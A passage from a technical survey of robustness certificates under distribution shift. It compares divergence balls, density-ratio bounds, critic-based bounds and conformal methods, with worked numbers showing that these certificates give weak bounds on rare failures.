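Researchers who publish certificates usually show that the failure bound is low at some radius, but rarely show that a natural shift falls within that radius. Many radii were not chosen to cover natural shifts. Li and colleagues point out that most generalization bounds for distributionally robust optimization let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, so these bounds account for sampling error but not for a lasting difference between P and Q.

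### Hellinger certificates at the scale of ImageNet

Weber and colleagues' certificate uses only the mean and variance of a model's loss on source data, so it works for networks of any size. They computed it for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind on that dataset. Their article plots the bounds as curves, but the formula gives the value for any error rate.

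| Hellinger radius | 5% error can reach | 24% error can reach | One-in-a-million failure can reach | Natural shifts whose smallest consistent radius is close to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5% | 30.3% | 0.5% | Income, other census regions to New England (0.06) |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 37.0% | 2.0% | ImageNetV2 (0.09), CIFAR-10.1 (0.11) |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 51.0% | 7.9% | Camelyon17's new hospital (0.22), yearbook portraits after 1970 (0.23) |
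| 0.3 | 36.9% | 65.2% | 17.3% | Public insurance (0.30), ASSISTments' new schools (0.31) |

The last column applies the coin calculation to changes in error rates or label frequencies, so a certificate with the listed radius may not cover these shifts. At best, a certificate that just reaches ImageNetV2 limits the error rate of a model that starts at 24% to about 36%, which is useful. The same radius limits the probability of the one-in-a-million failure only to 1.7%.

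Sampling error makes the bound for rare failures worse. Suppose a model has no failures in 10,000 test cases. The inequalities that Weber and colleagues use, at their 99% confidence level, then allow a source failure rate of up to 1.6%, and the certificate at radius 0.1 becomes 4.5% instead of 2.0%. (Their finite-sample formula seems to lack a term, because at radius zero it returns the measured error rate with no allowance for sampling. The 4.5% includes the missing term.)

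They also extend the certificate to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), so it can be checked against a natural shift. In the *Wild-Time* benchmark, the AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell from 0.909 to 0.729 over time. If the distributions of patients who died and patients who survived each move by a Hellinger distance of at most 0.1, the AUC cannot fall below 0.765. At least one group must therefore have moved by 0.12 or more, so a certificate with radius 0.1 would not have covered this shift.

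### Testing the certificate on constructed shifts

Weber and colleagues tested their bound on shifts whose exact Hellinger distance they could compute from class frequencies. For CIFAR-10 and Yelp, they generated 100,000 random class distributions by thinning out classes, removing them or adding classes that the model had never seen. The bound held but was clearly above the measured errors. They explain the gap by noting that random sampling may miss the worst label shift and that a Hellinger ball also contains many shifts that are not label shifts.

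The gap can be large even for a simple shift. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and gets 14% of one class wrong but only 4% of each other class, for an overall error rate of 5%. Doubling the share of the hard class from 10% to 20% gives a Hellinger distance of 0.10. The error rate rises to 6%, but the certificate's bound is 12.9%. Without new classes, label shift can't raise the error rate above 14%, but the bound keeps rising with the radius until it reaches 100%.

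Weber and colleagues' second test used a version of Colored MNIST in which the two colours are completely swapped in the test data, so a classifier that relies only on colour gets every training digit right and every test digit wrong. They mixed a share γ of the training distribution with 1 − γ of the test distribution. The two distributions have no coloured digit in common, so the Hellinger distance from the training distribution to the mixture is √(1 − √γ), or 0.23 when a tenth of the digits have swapped colours.

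The certificate was quite tight here because a mixture of this kind can reach the worst case. If the model never fails on P and always fails on the swapped digits, its error rate on the mixture is exactly 1 − γ, which is also the worst case at this radius. Real data could therefore produce the worst case if the model got everything new in the target wrong.

Neither test placed a natural shift inside the ball, which would require the estimate of Hellinger distance that Weber and colleagues leave open.

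### Certificates over transport distance

Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with a Wasserstein certificate that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi published in 2018. That certificate allows the inputs to move, at a price γ per unit of squared distance:

worst-case loss ≤ γ·r + average over source inputs X of the largest value of [loss(x) − γ·‖x − X‖²],

where r limits the average squared distance moved. Finding the largest value is tractable if γ is at least as large as L, a constant that limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The bound is therefore never below L·r, and for a loss between 0 and 1 it becomes vacuous by the time r reaches 1/L. For ordinary networks L can grow exponentially with depth, because the stretching factors of the layers multiply.

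The comparison used two classes of normally distributed points in the plane, with centres four units apart, and shifted every point by the same vector. The Wasserstein and Hellinger distances have exact formulas in this setting. The Wasserstein certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. It was also looser for larger networks, while network size barely affected the Hellinger certificate.

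Both bounds are loose in a numerical example. If no layer stretches its input, L is about 1.4 for a three-layer network, and the Wasserstein bound reaches 100% once every point has moved by 0.83. That shift has a Hellinger distance of 0.29 and would raise the error rate of the best linear classifier from 2.3% to 6.2%, but the Hellinger certificate allows an error rate of up to 28%. The example favours Hellinger distance because the two distributions always overlap. Raw photographs from two collections may not overlap at all, and then the Hellinger certificate is vacuous too.

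Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid the constant L by randomly changing each image before classifying it, for example by randomly scaling its red, green and blue channels. Two similar images then produce overlapping distributions of randomized images, so the model's average accuracy on them cannot differ by much. If ψ is concave and ψ(d) bounds the total variation distance between the distributions for two images at distance d, then a shift with Wasserstein distance r changes the accuracy by at most ψ(r).

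For colour shifts, the distance between two images is the length of the vector of base-2 logarithms of the factors by which the three channels have changed, so doubling one channel counts as 1. For a model that uses normally distributed random colour changes with standard deviation σ, ψ(r) is erf(r/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. For one of the paper's models, which uses σ = 10, an average colour change of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and an average change of 5 lowers it by at most 20.

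Some randomizations make ψ zero. If the model rotates the hue of every image by a random angle, an image and its hue-shifted copy give the same cloud, so the accuracy is the same for hue shifts of any size. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, and 87.1% for colour shifts of any size by keeping one random colour channel. They used ResNet-110, which scored 93.5% on the original test set when Recht and colleagues tested it, so the randomization seems to lower accuracy by about six points, though the two training set-ups differ.

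These radii cannot cover a re-collected test set, because the distance between two images is infinite unless one is a recoloured copy of the other and their labels match. CIFAR-10.1 consists of different photographs, so it is infinitely far from CIFAR-10. Kumar and colleagues leave changes in weather, user preferences and facial expressions to future work. They call their colour changes natural, but these changes are constructed by the definition used here.

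A rare failure is sure to stay rare only if ψ is zero or nearly zero. With σ = 10, the average colour change could be at most 0.0002 to keep a one-in-a-million failure below ten in a million. A change of that size is equivalent to brightening one channel by about 0.016%.

### Bounds that use unlabelled target data

Another approach is to look at the target inputs before stating a bound. Many such bounds exist for domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled source data for use on unlabelled target data. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 of them. According to its overview, none of the original papers computed the whole bound on data, and all but three of the bounds contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels.

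They computed four bounds in favourable conditions, with pure covariate shift and a known Γ. One task used handwritten digits. The other used two public collections of chest X-rays, and the model had to recognise images with no finding. For the X-rays, the source contained all of the first collection and a fifth of the second, and the target was the rest of the second. Images from the second collection made up 9% of the source and all of the target, so Γ was about 11.

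All four bounds exceeded 100% on both tasks. The cause was mainly sampling error, which Γ then amplified. In the variant that reweights source errors to match the target, the bound has the form

(weighted source error)/c + Γ·(K + ln(1/δ))/(2c(1 − c)·m),

where m is the number of labelled examples, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, c is a free constant between 0 and 1, and K measures in nats how far training moved the network's weights. With c = ½, m = 50,000 and K = 2,500, the last term would be about 0.1 without a shift and 1.1 with Γ = 11.

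Breitholtz and Johansson then trained the network briefly on part of the data, measured K from that point instead of from random weights, and evaluated the bound on the rest of the data. This brought some of the bounds below 100%. The reweighted bound was the tightest of those that need no target labels. These bounds apply to a random network close to the trained one, and the calculation assumes the density ratios are known exactly.

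These results are only weak evidence against certificates that use a separate test set, because most of the looseness came from evaluating a model on its own training data. They do show that a real application would have to assume Γ is finite. It was finite here because Breitholtz and Johansson had mixed a fifth of one collection into the source, but a hospital with only its own X-rays can't be sure that it would be finite for another hospital's.

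Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, give a bound that they did test on natural shifts. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on target images. If even the best critic can disagree only a little more on the target than on the source, the model's error rate probably hasn't risen much either. The bound is

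target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + √((n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ)/(2·n_S·n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images. Suppose a model makes errors on 6% of source images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 14% of target images. With 10,000 images of each kind and 99% confidence, the bound is 6 + 12 + 3.4 = 21.4%.

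The images on which the critic disagrees form an event, so the two disagreement rates cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the inputs. The bound therefore resembles the worst case p + r for total variation, but here r covers only events that a simple critic can pick out. Two collections of photographs can be at total variation distance 1 because of compression artefacts and still give a small r.

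Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, whose shifts included the replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, hospital data from Camelyon17, and artificial blur and noise. They pool results across all shifts and training methods, but separate out the methods that train a network to make source and target data indistinguishable.

| Method | How often the true error stayed within the prediction | Average distance from the true error |
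|---|---|---|
| Four earlier methods of predicting accuracy | 12% to 30% | 7 to 11 points |
| Critic trained on the model's class scores | 98.9% | 15 points |
| Critic trained on all last-layer features | 100% | 28 points |
| Critic on class scores, networks trained to hide the difference | 75% | 9 points |

A bound that is 15 points too high on average is still useful for ordinary error rates, and the ball certificates above have no comparable record on natural shifts. But the main support for the method is its record, because its guarantee depends on an assumption that nobody can check without target labels. The assumption is that the true labels disagree with the model no more than the critic does, after subtracting disagreement on the source. Rosenfeld and Garg note that this is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They expected it to fail for networks trained to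 hide the difference between source and target, and the last row shows that it does.

The critic must also be nearly the best possible, because a weak critic makes the bound too low. Training uses a smooth substitute for the disagreement rate, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that their substitute produced more disagreement than two earlier ones. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that such substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data, optimizing the substitute may not optimize the quantity it replaces. This suggests that more data alone may not fix a weak critic.

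This method cannot give useful bounds on rare failures. With equal numbers of source and target images, lowering the sampling term to one in 100,000 would take about 115 billion of each. Even for ordinary errors, the term is 19 percentage points for the smallest target sets in the experiments, which have 68 images.

### Measured distances in the worst-case formulas

The next table puts the smallest consistent radius of each natural shift into the worst-case formulas for chi-squared and KL. Each radius is the largest available lower bound for that shift.

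| Shift | Radius | 5% error can reach | 24% error can reach | One-in-a-million failure can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | χ² = 0.081 | 11.2% | 36.2% | 0.029% |
| ImageNetV2 | KL = 0.035 | 11.7% | 35.8% | 0.47% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | χ² = 0.127 | 12.8% | 39.2% | 0.036% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | KL = 0.053 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 0.68% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | χ² = 0.38 | 18.4% | 50.3% | 0.062% |
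| Income, California to Puerto Rico | KL = 0.23 | 25.3% | 55.7% | 2.5% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | χ² = 0.83 | 24.9% | 62.9% | 0.091% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | KL = 0.24 | 25.8% | 56.4% | 2.6% |
| ASSISTments, new schools | χ² = 1.99 | 35.7% | 84.2% | 0.14% |
| ASSISTments, new schools | KL = 0.487 | 37.2% | 70.8% | 5.0% |

For a 5% error rate, every bound in the table is informative, though a bound of 37% may be too high for some users. For a 24% error rate, the replicated test sets still give usable bounds, but the larger shifts push the bound past 50%. For the one-in-a-million failure, even a typical replication radius lets the rate rise about 300-fold, to about 0.03%, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, or about 5,000-fold, to about 0.5%, with a KL divergence of 0.04.

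ImageNetV2's smallest consistent radii are far larger than the radii that allow a tenfold rise in this failure, by factors of about 1,000 for chi-squared, 2,500 for KL and 14,000 for total variation.

These are also the most favourable figures, because the true distances can only be larger. In the cases worked out earlier, ImageNetV2 had a KL divergence of up to 0.117 under the simple model in which re-collection changes only the difficulty of the images. At that radius, a 5% error rate can rise to 18.5%, a 24% error rate to 46%, and the rate of the rare failure to 1.4%. If the target contains anything absent from the source, KL and chi-squared are infinite, so the bound is 100% for every failure.

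The bounds for ordinary errors are partly circular. If we compute the radius from ResNet-152's errors on ImageNetV2, the model's worst-case error rate at that radius is the error rate we started with. The calculation gives new information only about other models, other failures, or a future shift that someone expects to be no larger than this one. Bounds are needed for rare failures because nobody can measure those directly, but a radius estimated from ordinary errors gives bounds on rare failures that are too weak to be useful.

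A bound can also be judged by how many labelled target cases would give the same assurance. By the 3/n limit for samples without failures, the bound of 0.03% for a chi-squared radius of 0.1 is equivalent to about 9,500 failure-free target cases. The bound of 0.5% for a KL radius of 0.04 is equivalent to about 570, and the bound of 12.5% for ImageNetV2's total variation radius to 24. A user who can collect a few hundred labelled cases at the new site gets about as strong a bound as the KL certificate gives, if none of them fail, and doesn't have to guess a radius. The certificate's advantage is that it applies before any target data exist.

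A density-ratio bound looks much better. The changes in error rate at ImageNetV2 and at ASSISTments' new schools are consistent with Γ as low as 1.6 and 6.4, and at those values a one-in-a-million failure would stay below seven in a million. But these are the least trustworthy radii, because an ordinary classifier's error rate gives the ratio for only one common event.

A chi-squared ball gradually becomes less useful as failures go from ordinary errors to one-in-a-million events. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case error rate is about 2.4 times the source rate when the source rate is 5%, 4 times at 1% and 11 times at 0.1%. If one failure in 1,000 is tolerable, the source rate can be at most about one in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 test cases without a failure, which is a lot but feasible. If only one in a million is tolerable, the source rate can be at most about one in 100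 billion. With a KL radius of 0.04, even the one-in-1,000 target needs a source rate of about 10⁻²¹.

### Do real shifts resemble the worst case?

The worst distribution in a ball puts all its extra probability on the cases where the model fails. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that real shifts don't do this, because neither the target distribution nor the true labels respond to the model. They add that if real shifts were worst-case, the model's accuracy on the target would be zero.

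Data from the earlier sections support these bounds. In the next table, the chi-squared radius comes from an event other than the model's own errors, such as a change in label frequency or another model's errors, so the worst-case bound is not automatically true.

| Shift and model | χ² at least | Error on source | Worst-case error | Actual error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in New England, LightGBM | 0.027 | 17.8% | 24.1% | 19.1% |
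| CIFAR-10.1, best model | 0.127 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico, XGBoost | 0.38 | 18.6% | 42.6% | 28.3% |
| Public insurance, XGBoost | 0.98 | 19.5% | 58.7% | 33.9% |

The actual increases are between a fifth and two thirds of the largest possible increases. These fractions would be smaller with the true radii, which are larger. But the fractions are much larger than the random-shift model of the replication studies would predict, so the extra probability falls partly on the cases that are hard for a model.

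All of this evidence concerns common errors. The target sets contain hundreds or thousands of items, so a failure that became 100 times more common, rising from one in a million to one in 10,000, could easily be missing from them. The average error rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. So the replies above, which rest on average accuracy, don't show how often a rare failure becomes much more common.

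Rarer errors seem to multiply more on the replicated test sets. On CIFAR-10.1, an error rate of 14.4% grew by a factor of 1.9, one of 6.5% by 2.3, and one of 1.6% by 2.8. When the error rates are converted to normal quantiles, these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to an original failure rate of one in a million gives a new rate of about nine in a million, and the same calculation for ImageNetV2 gives about 16 in a million. If real rare failures followed these lines, they would become roughly ten times as common under a replication, whereas the balls allow increases of hundreds or thousands of times.

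This extrapolation is fragile because it goes from error rates of 1.6% or more down to a rate over 10,000 times smaller. It also assumes that rare failures come from the same kind of difficulty as ordinary mistakes, only more extreme. That may be reasonable for blurred or unusual photographs, but not for failures with a specific trigger, such as a particular implant in an X-ray or an odd combination of instructions in a prompt.

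Suppose that such a trigger occurs in one source case in a million and always causes a failure, and that it occurs in one case in 1,000 at a new site because the local supplier uses that implant. Failures from the trigger become a thousand times as common. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is only 0.001 and the KL divergence is 0.006, about a sixth of ImageNetV2's smallest consistent radius, while the overall error rate rises by at most 0.1 points. Chi-squared is about 1 and Γ is 1,000, so those distances would reveal the shift if we could estimate them. But a sample of 10,000 source cases would almost certainly not include the trigger, so we would have no data for estimating the ratio.

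## Which assumptions allow a smaller radius?

A chi-squared ball large enough to include a re-collected test set also includes distributions that re-collection would not plausibly produce, such as one that makes a one-in-a-million failure 300 times as common and changes almost nothing else. Assumptions about how real shifts behave can exclude these distributions and so lower the failure bound. The guarantee then depends on the assumptions as well as the radius, and source data alone can't confirm either.

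### A radius for the score alone

Many guarantees, like those for the prediction sets of Cauchois and colleagues, depend on the data only through one score per case, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome. The model fails when this score exceeds a threshold. For these guarantees, the radius in the worst-case formulas can be the distance between the score distributions.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) use this to predict whether a running machine will meet a formal requirement. In one example, a simulated F-16 aircraft must stay at least 60 feet above the ground for 105 time steps. A neural network predicts the last five steps from the first part of the flight. The score is the predicted safety margin minus the actual one. They use 2,000 simulated flights to choose a threshold that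 the score rarely exceeds, so the actual margin is probably at least the predicted margin minus the threshold.

To keep the failure rate below 20% for every distribution within a total variation radius r, the score may exceed the threshold in at most 20% − r of source flights. If r reaches 20%, the threshold is infinite and the prediction is uninformative.

The source flights are copies of one trajectory with normal noise added at each step. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the source flights and 3.5 feet in the target flights. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total variation distance of 0.142 between the source and target scores. Between whole flights, each with 106 noisy heights, the distance is about 0.74, and a radius that large would make the threshold infinite. The method reached its 80% target with the score-level radius, but the version without a radius did not.

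The next table adds the paper's simulated robot arm, which moves a box, and the simulated drones from a follow-up paper, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The last column follows from the rule above.

| System | Change from source to target | TV between scores | Source failure rate needed for 20% on the target |
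|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Noise from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 | 5.8% |
| Robot arm, full trajectories | Box starts up to 1 cm further along two axes | 0.051 | 14.9% |
| Robot arm, shortened trajectories | Same | 0.076 | 12.4% |
| One drone in a swarm of five | Reference speed from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 2.8% |
| Swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones | Same | 0.140, 0.077, 0.145 | 6.0%, 12.3%, 5.5% |
| Swarm of five, largest value for three prediction networks | Same | 0.217 | None is low enough |

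A speed change of less than 2% shifted one drone's scores by more than 0.125, the shift that classifier errors imply for CIFAR-10.1. The scores depend on a network trained to predict flights at the original speed, and its errors may grow quickly at other speeds. The radius therefore applies to only one network and one requirement.

Both papers cite the gap between simulators and real machines as motivation, but their source and target data all come from simulators, so none of these numbers measures that gap. The estimates are also noisy. Zhao and colleagues fit smooth curves to the scores of 800 robot-arm trajectories from each distribution and compare the curves. With a common choice of smoothing, two samples of 800 from the same normal distribution would differ by about 0.05, so their estimate of 0.051 is hard to distinguish from no shift.

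Setting the radius this way requires trajectories from the target, which nobody has before deployment. Both papers suggest treating the radius as a tuning parameter, as engineers do in robust control. A small score-level radius does little to limit rare failures, because a shift within total variation r can still add up to r to the failure rate. Even with a radius of 0.051, a one-in-a-million failure rate could rise to 5.1%.

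### Separate budgets for inputs and outcomes

Unlabelled target data show how the inputs have changed but not how the outcomes have changed at a given input. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, therefore estimate the covariate shift and assume a radius only for the conditional shift. Applied to a failure rate, their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, and use its output to estimate the density ratio w(x) of the inputs.
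2. Weight each source case by w(x). The weighted failure rate is the rate to expect if the inputs changed and the relation of Y to X did not.
3. Put the weighted rate into the worst-case formula, with a radius ρ that limits the divergence between the distributions of Y at each input.

The last step works because the two-coin argument holds at each input separately and the worst-case rate is a concave function of the original rate. The average of the worst-case rates over inputs is therefore at most the worst-case rate for the average original rate.

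Suppose a model is wrong about 4% of patients under 65 and 10% of older patients, and the share of older patients grows from a sixth to a half. Reweighting for the new age mix raises the expected error rate from 5% to 7%. If the conditional shift is at most 0.01 nats at each input, the error rate stays below 10.9%. The change in age alone has a KL divergence of 0.294 nats, so a single ball around the source would need a radius of about 0.304 to cover both shifts, and a ball that large allows an error rate of up to 29%.

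Ai and Ren compared the two approaches on prediction sets with an 80% coverage target, using KL budgets between 0.001 and 0.04 for the conditional shift. They set the single ball's radius to the same budget plus the estimated KL divergence between the input distributions.

- For income, the model learned from New York census records and made predictions for South Dakota, with 2,000 records from each state in each run.
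- For the sharing of COVID headlines, the source was a study of whether a reminder about accuracy makes people more discerning, and the target was its replication by another team. The model predicted how willing each participant was to share the headlines.
- For an educational programme, the researchers generated the outcomes of 10,391 real students from a model and hid two of the students' characteristics, so this shift is constructed.

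The results were similar on all three. Ordinary sets covered too few cases, and reweighting alone helped on the first two but did not fix this. The single ball produced sets much larger than necessary, and some of its intervals on the COVID data were infinite. Sets with separate budgets were much smaller and covered about 80% of cases over a wide range of budgets.

A fourth test, on fully simulated data, provides limited evidence because the theory already predicts its result. Ai and Ren built the shift by making errors beyond a cutoff 1.59 times as likely, which raises their probability from 6.3% to 10%. That is the worst distribution for a 10% failure rate, so coverage should exactly match its 90% target with the true budget of 0.01, and the observed match was almost exact.

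The real data provide little evidence about whether the budget was right. The theorem requires the conditional shift to stay within the budget at almost every input, and the paper does not report the largest conditional shift in the real data. If the chance of earning over $50,000 goes from 10% to 20% for a certain kind of person, their divergence is 0.044, which exceeds the largest budget tested. Some South Dakotans may well differ that much from similar New Yorkers. Coverage could hold even then, because the real shift was not the worst one.

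The guarantee also assumes that every input possible under the target is possible under the source, and it loses coverage as the estimated weights depart from the true ones. Without a conditional shift, an average error of 0.1 in the weights can reduce coverage by up to 5 percentage points. Ai and Ren give another version that estimates the distribution of scores at each input. Its coverage loss depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in that distribution, so the loss stays small if either estimate is accurate.

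The remaining KL budget is still too large for rare failures. A budget of only 0.005 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to rise to about 870 in a million. If a photograph has only one possible label, any change in how it is labelled makes its conditional KL divergence infinite.

### The target as a part of the source

If no event is more than Γ times likelier under Q than under P, then P is a mixture in which a share of at least 1/Γ is distributed exactly like Q. So a density-ratio bound amounts to assuming that the target population already exists inside the source data, as a group with share s = 1/Γ. The worst-case rate is

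q = p/s, up to 100%.

In the worst case, all failures happen within one group. A failure rate of one in a million across the source then becomes 10 in a million in a group that makes up a tenth of the source, and 1,000 in a million in a group that makes up a thousandth.

The bound is less helpful for ordinary errors. In the Amazon review task described earlier, a model was wrong about 28.1% of ratings on average, and about 46.2% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy. Its error rate on the worst tenth of reviewers was therefore at least 1.6 times the average. For a group with a 10% share, the bound on the error rate is 100%.

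The bound also requires as many test cases from a group as testing that group alone would. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million in every group with a 1% share requires a source failure rate of at most one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million failure-free test cases to show. About three million of those come from any given group of that size, and three million failure-free cases from that group alone would give the same guarantee for it. The advantage of the bound is that nobody has to know in advance which group the target will be.

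Small changes can make Γ infinite, which violates the assumption. When the robot arm's box started up to 1 cm further along each axis, 9.75% of the new starting positions lay outside the old range, so Γ is infinite. In the F-16 example, Γ is infinite because the ratio of the two noise densities grows without limit as the noise gets larger. A height error of more than 5.9 feet, which has a probability of 5% under the source, becomes 1.9 times as likely. An error of more than 15 feet becomes 32 times as likely, rising from 0.57 in a million to 18 in a million. Applying the 1.9 ratio to these rarer errors would underestimate their increase by a factor of 17.

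Ai and Ren prefer to limit the average conditional shift rather than the ratio, because the ratio can be unbounded in a few unlikely cases while the average stays small. That is sensible for 80% prediction sets, but the rare failures may occur in those unlikely cases.

A more cautious assumption allows a share η of the target to be entirely new and limits the ratio only for the rest. The failure rate is then at most (1 − η)·Γp + η. With η = 0.1% and Γ = 10, the bound for the one-in-a-million failure is about 1,010 in a million, nearly all of it from the new share. So this assumption is useful for rare failures only if almost none of the target is new.

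### Radii from past environments

If a model has already moved to several hospitals or regions, those moves show how large shifts tend to be. We can treat each environment as a random draw from a population of environments, which *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) calls a meta-distribution. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. A central server can collect the model's failure rate on each client's data and use these rates to predict how the model will do for new clients.

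Their result for new clients from the same population is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every limit λ at once, the share of all clients with an error rate of at least λ is at most

(share of the K observed clients with a measured error rate of at least λ − a) + √(ln(2(K + 1)/δ)/(2K)),

where a = √(ln((K + 1)/δ)/(2n)) allows for having only n test cases per client. With 500 clients, 1,000 cases each and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.10 and a is 0.068. If no client's measured error rate is above 20%, this shows that at most 10% of all clients have a true error rate of 26.8% or more.

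The same counting works for distances. Suppose the radius is the largest distance from P to any of K past environments. If the next environment is drawn from the same population, it lies outside this radius with probability at most 1/(K + 1). The table gives the number of past environments each kind of statement requires.

| Statement | x = 10% | x = 5% | x = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next environment lies beyond the largest past distance with probability at most x | 9 | 19 | 99 |
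| With 95% confidence, at most a share x of all environments lies beyond the largest past distance | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| With 95% confidence, for every possible radius, the true share beyond it is at most x above the observed share | 495 | about 2,300 | about 74,500 |

The last row uses the formula of Najafi and colleagues without the allowance a. It is so demanding because it covers every radius at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

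Few collections of real data have that many environments. Camelyon17 has five hospitals. Using one as the source gives four distances, and the probability that a sixth hospital is farther from the source than all four could be as high as 20%. The WhyShift benchmark has no further states to predict, but its 50 target states would be enough to lower this probability to 2% for another state.

Covering more environments also requires a larger radius. Spini's KL distances from the Oregon experiment to 51 populations have a median of 0.36, and within a radius of that size a 5% error rate can rise to as much as 32%. Covering all 51 populations takes a radius of 1.61, within which the error rate can reach 73%. Past error rates also give only lower bounds on past distances, so the largest of these bounds may be well below the largest true distance.

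Najafi and colleagues also consider a new network with a different mix of clients, such as users in New York instead of Hong Kong. They bound the average error rate there by reweighting the observed clients as unfavourably as a chosen divergence radius allows. A given radius raises the error rate less when it applies to clients than to individual cases, because reweighting a client changes the weight of its failures and successes by the same factor. Suppose clients' error rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, a chi-squared radius of 0.1 on the mix of clients raises the average to at most 11.6%, while the same radius on individual cases allows up to 19.5%.

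The method assumes a budget for the new network rather than learning it. A second version uses transport distance to allow for kinds of client not seen before. In that version, each client also reports its worst error rate within a Wasserstein ball around its own data.

The evidence comes from constructed shifts among simulated clients, not from real hospitals or phones. The experiments gave each of 1,000 clients 1,000 images from collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and varied the class proportions or applied random transformations to the images. The bounds from 500 clients held for the whole population. They also held for shifts between networks, which were simulated by changing the mix of image resolutions or colour schemes.

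### Small movements plus a few large ones

Many natural shifts change every case slightly. If a hospital's slides are all a little darker, total variation between the images may still be close to 1. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball describes this kind of shift with two numbers, ε and ρ. Q lies in the ball if we can turn P into Q by moving all but a share ρ of the probability a distance of at most ε. The remaining share can go anywhere. When ε = 0, this is a total variation ball of radius ρ.

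Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, take this construction for prediction sets from work by Aolaritei and others in 2025. Applied to scores, the bound has a short proof. If a case fails under Q, its score is above the threshold c. Either the score moved by at most ε, so it was above c − ε under P, or it belongs to the share ρ that can go anywhere. Hence

q ≤ P(score above c − ε) + ρ.

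For 95% coverage, the threshold is therefore the source score's quantile at level 95% + ρ, plus ε. Suppose ρ = 0.01 and scores can move by ε = 0.1 metres. If 96% of a robot's prediction errors on source data are below 1.1 metres, the threshold is 1.2 metres. The earlier bound for Wasserstein balls, which adds r/d to the probability of being within d of a failure, is the special case ε = d and ρ = r/d.

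For the F-16 noise, bounding the shift with two numbers, a distance ε and the probability ρ of moving farther than ε, gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than total variation distance does. To turn noise with a standard deviation of 3 feet into noise with 3.5, we can stretch every height error by a sixth. Only errors above 15 feet then move by more than 2.5 feet, and their probability is 0.57 in a million. So the shift lies in the ball with ε = 2.5 feet and ρ = 0.57 in a million. If an error above 15 feet counts as a failure, the target failure rate is at most the source probability of an error above 12.5 feet plus ρ, about 31 in a million. The true target rate is 18 in a million. The total variation distance for a single reading is 0.074, which would only limit the failure rate to 7.4%.

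This is the only bound in this section that stays close to the true rate of a rare failure when the shift makes Γ infinite. But it relies on knowing how the noise changes, even far into the tail. In real data we have separate samples from P and Q and don't know which case in P became which case in Q. Even 10,000 matched pairs with no large movement would show only that ρ is below about 0.0003. The bound also helps little for a model that often comes close to failing, because the first term is then large for any useful ε.

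### Recalibrating when conditions change

Rahaman and colleagues combine these balls with a way to avoid covering the whole shift. A vehicle has to plan a path among people or cars that it doesn't control, and their behaviour depends on conditions such as traffic density or road visibility. A radius large enough for every possible density would make the vehicle very cautious. Instead, the method adjusts to the density it observes:

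1. Train a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to produce either trajectories or prediction errors for a given value of the observed condition.
2. While driving, observe the condition and generate synthetic calibration data for it.
3. Compute regions that contain the other road users with the required probability, and enlarge them by a margin for the difference between the synthetic and the real distribution.
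4. Plan the next steps around those regions, then repeat.

The radius now has to cover only the error of the generative model, not the change from one traffic density to another. Rahaman and colleagues report that planned paths in a simulator of moving agents stayed safe with the required probability under several kinds of shift. An earlier method that calibrated once on fixed training data led to more safety violations. The researchers also found that the extra margin was needed even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

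The method assumes that the observed condition captures whatever has changed. If pedestrians in a new city step into the road more often at the same traffic density, the synthetic data will still reflect pedestrian behavior in the old city, and the margin has to cover the whole difference. The radius also has to cover the generative model's error, and showing that it is large enough again requires data from the deployment setting.

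### Does a radius fitted to past shifts hold for the next one?

The 1/(K + 1) rule assumes that the next environment is drawn from the same population as the past ones. Time trends break this assumption. For the yearbook portraits, a radius fitted to the average error over the later years would have been too small for the worst period. Selection also breaks it. For example, hospitals that took part in a study may be better organised than the next one to buy the model.

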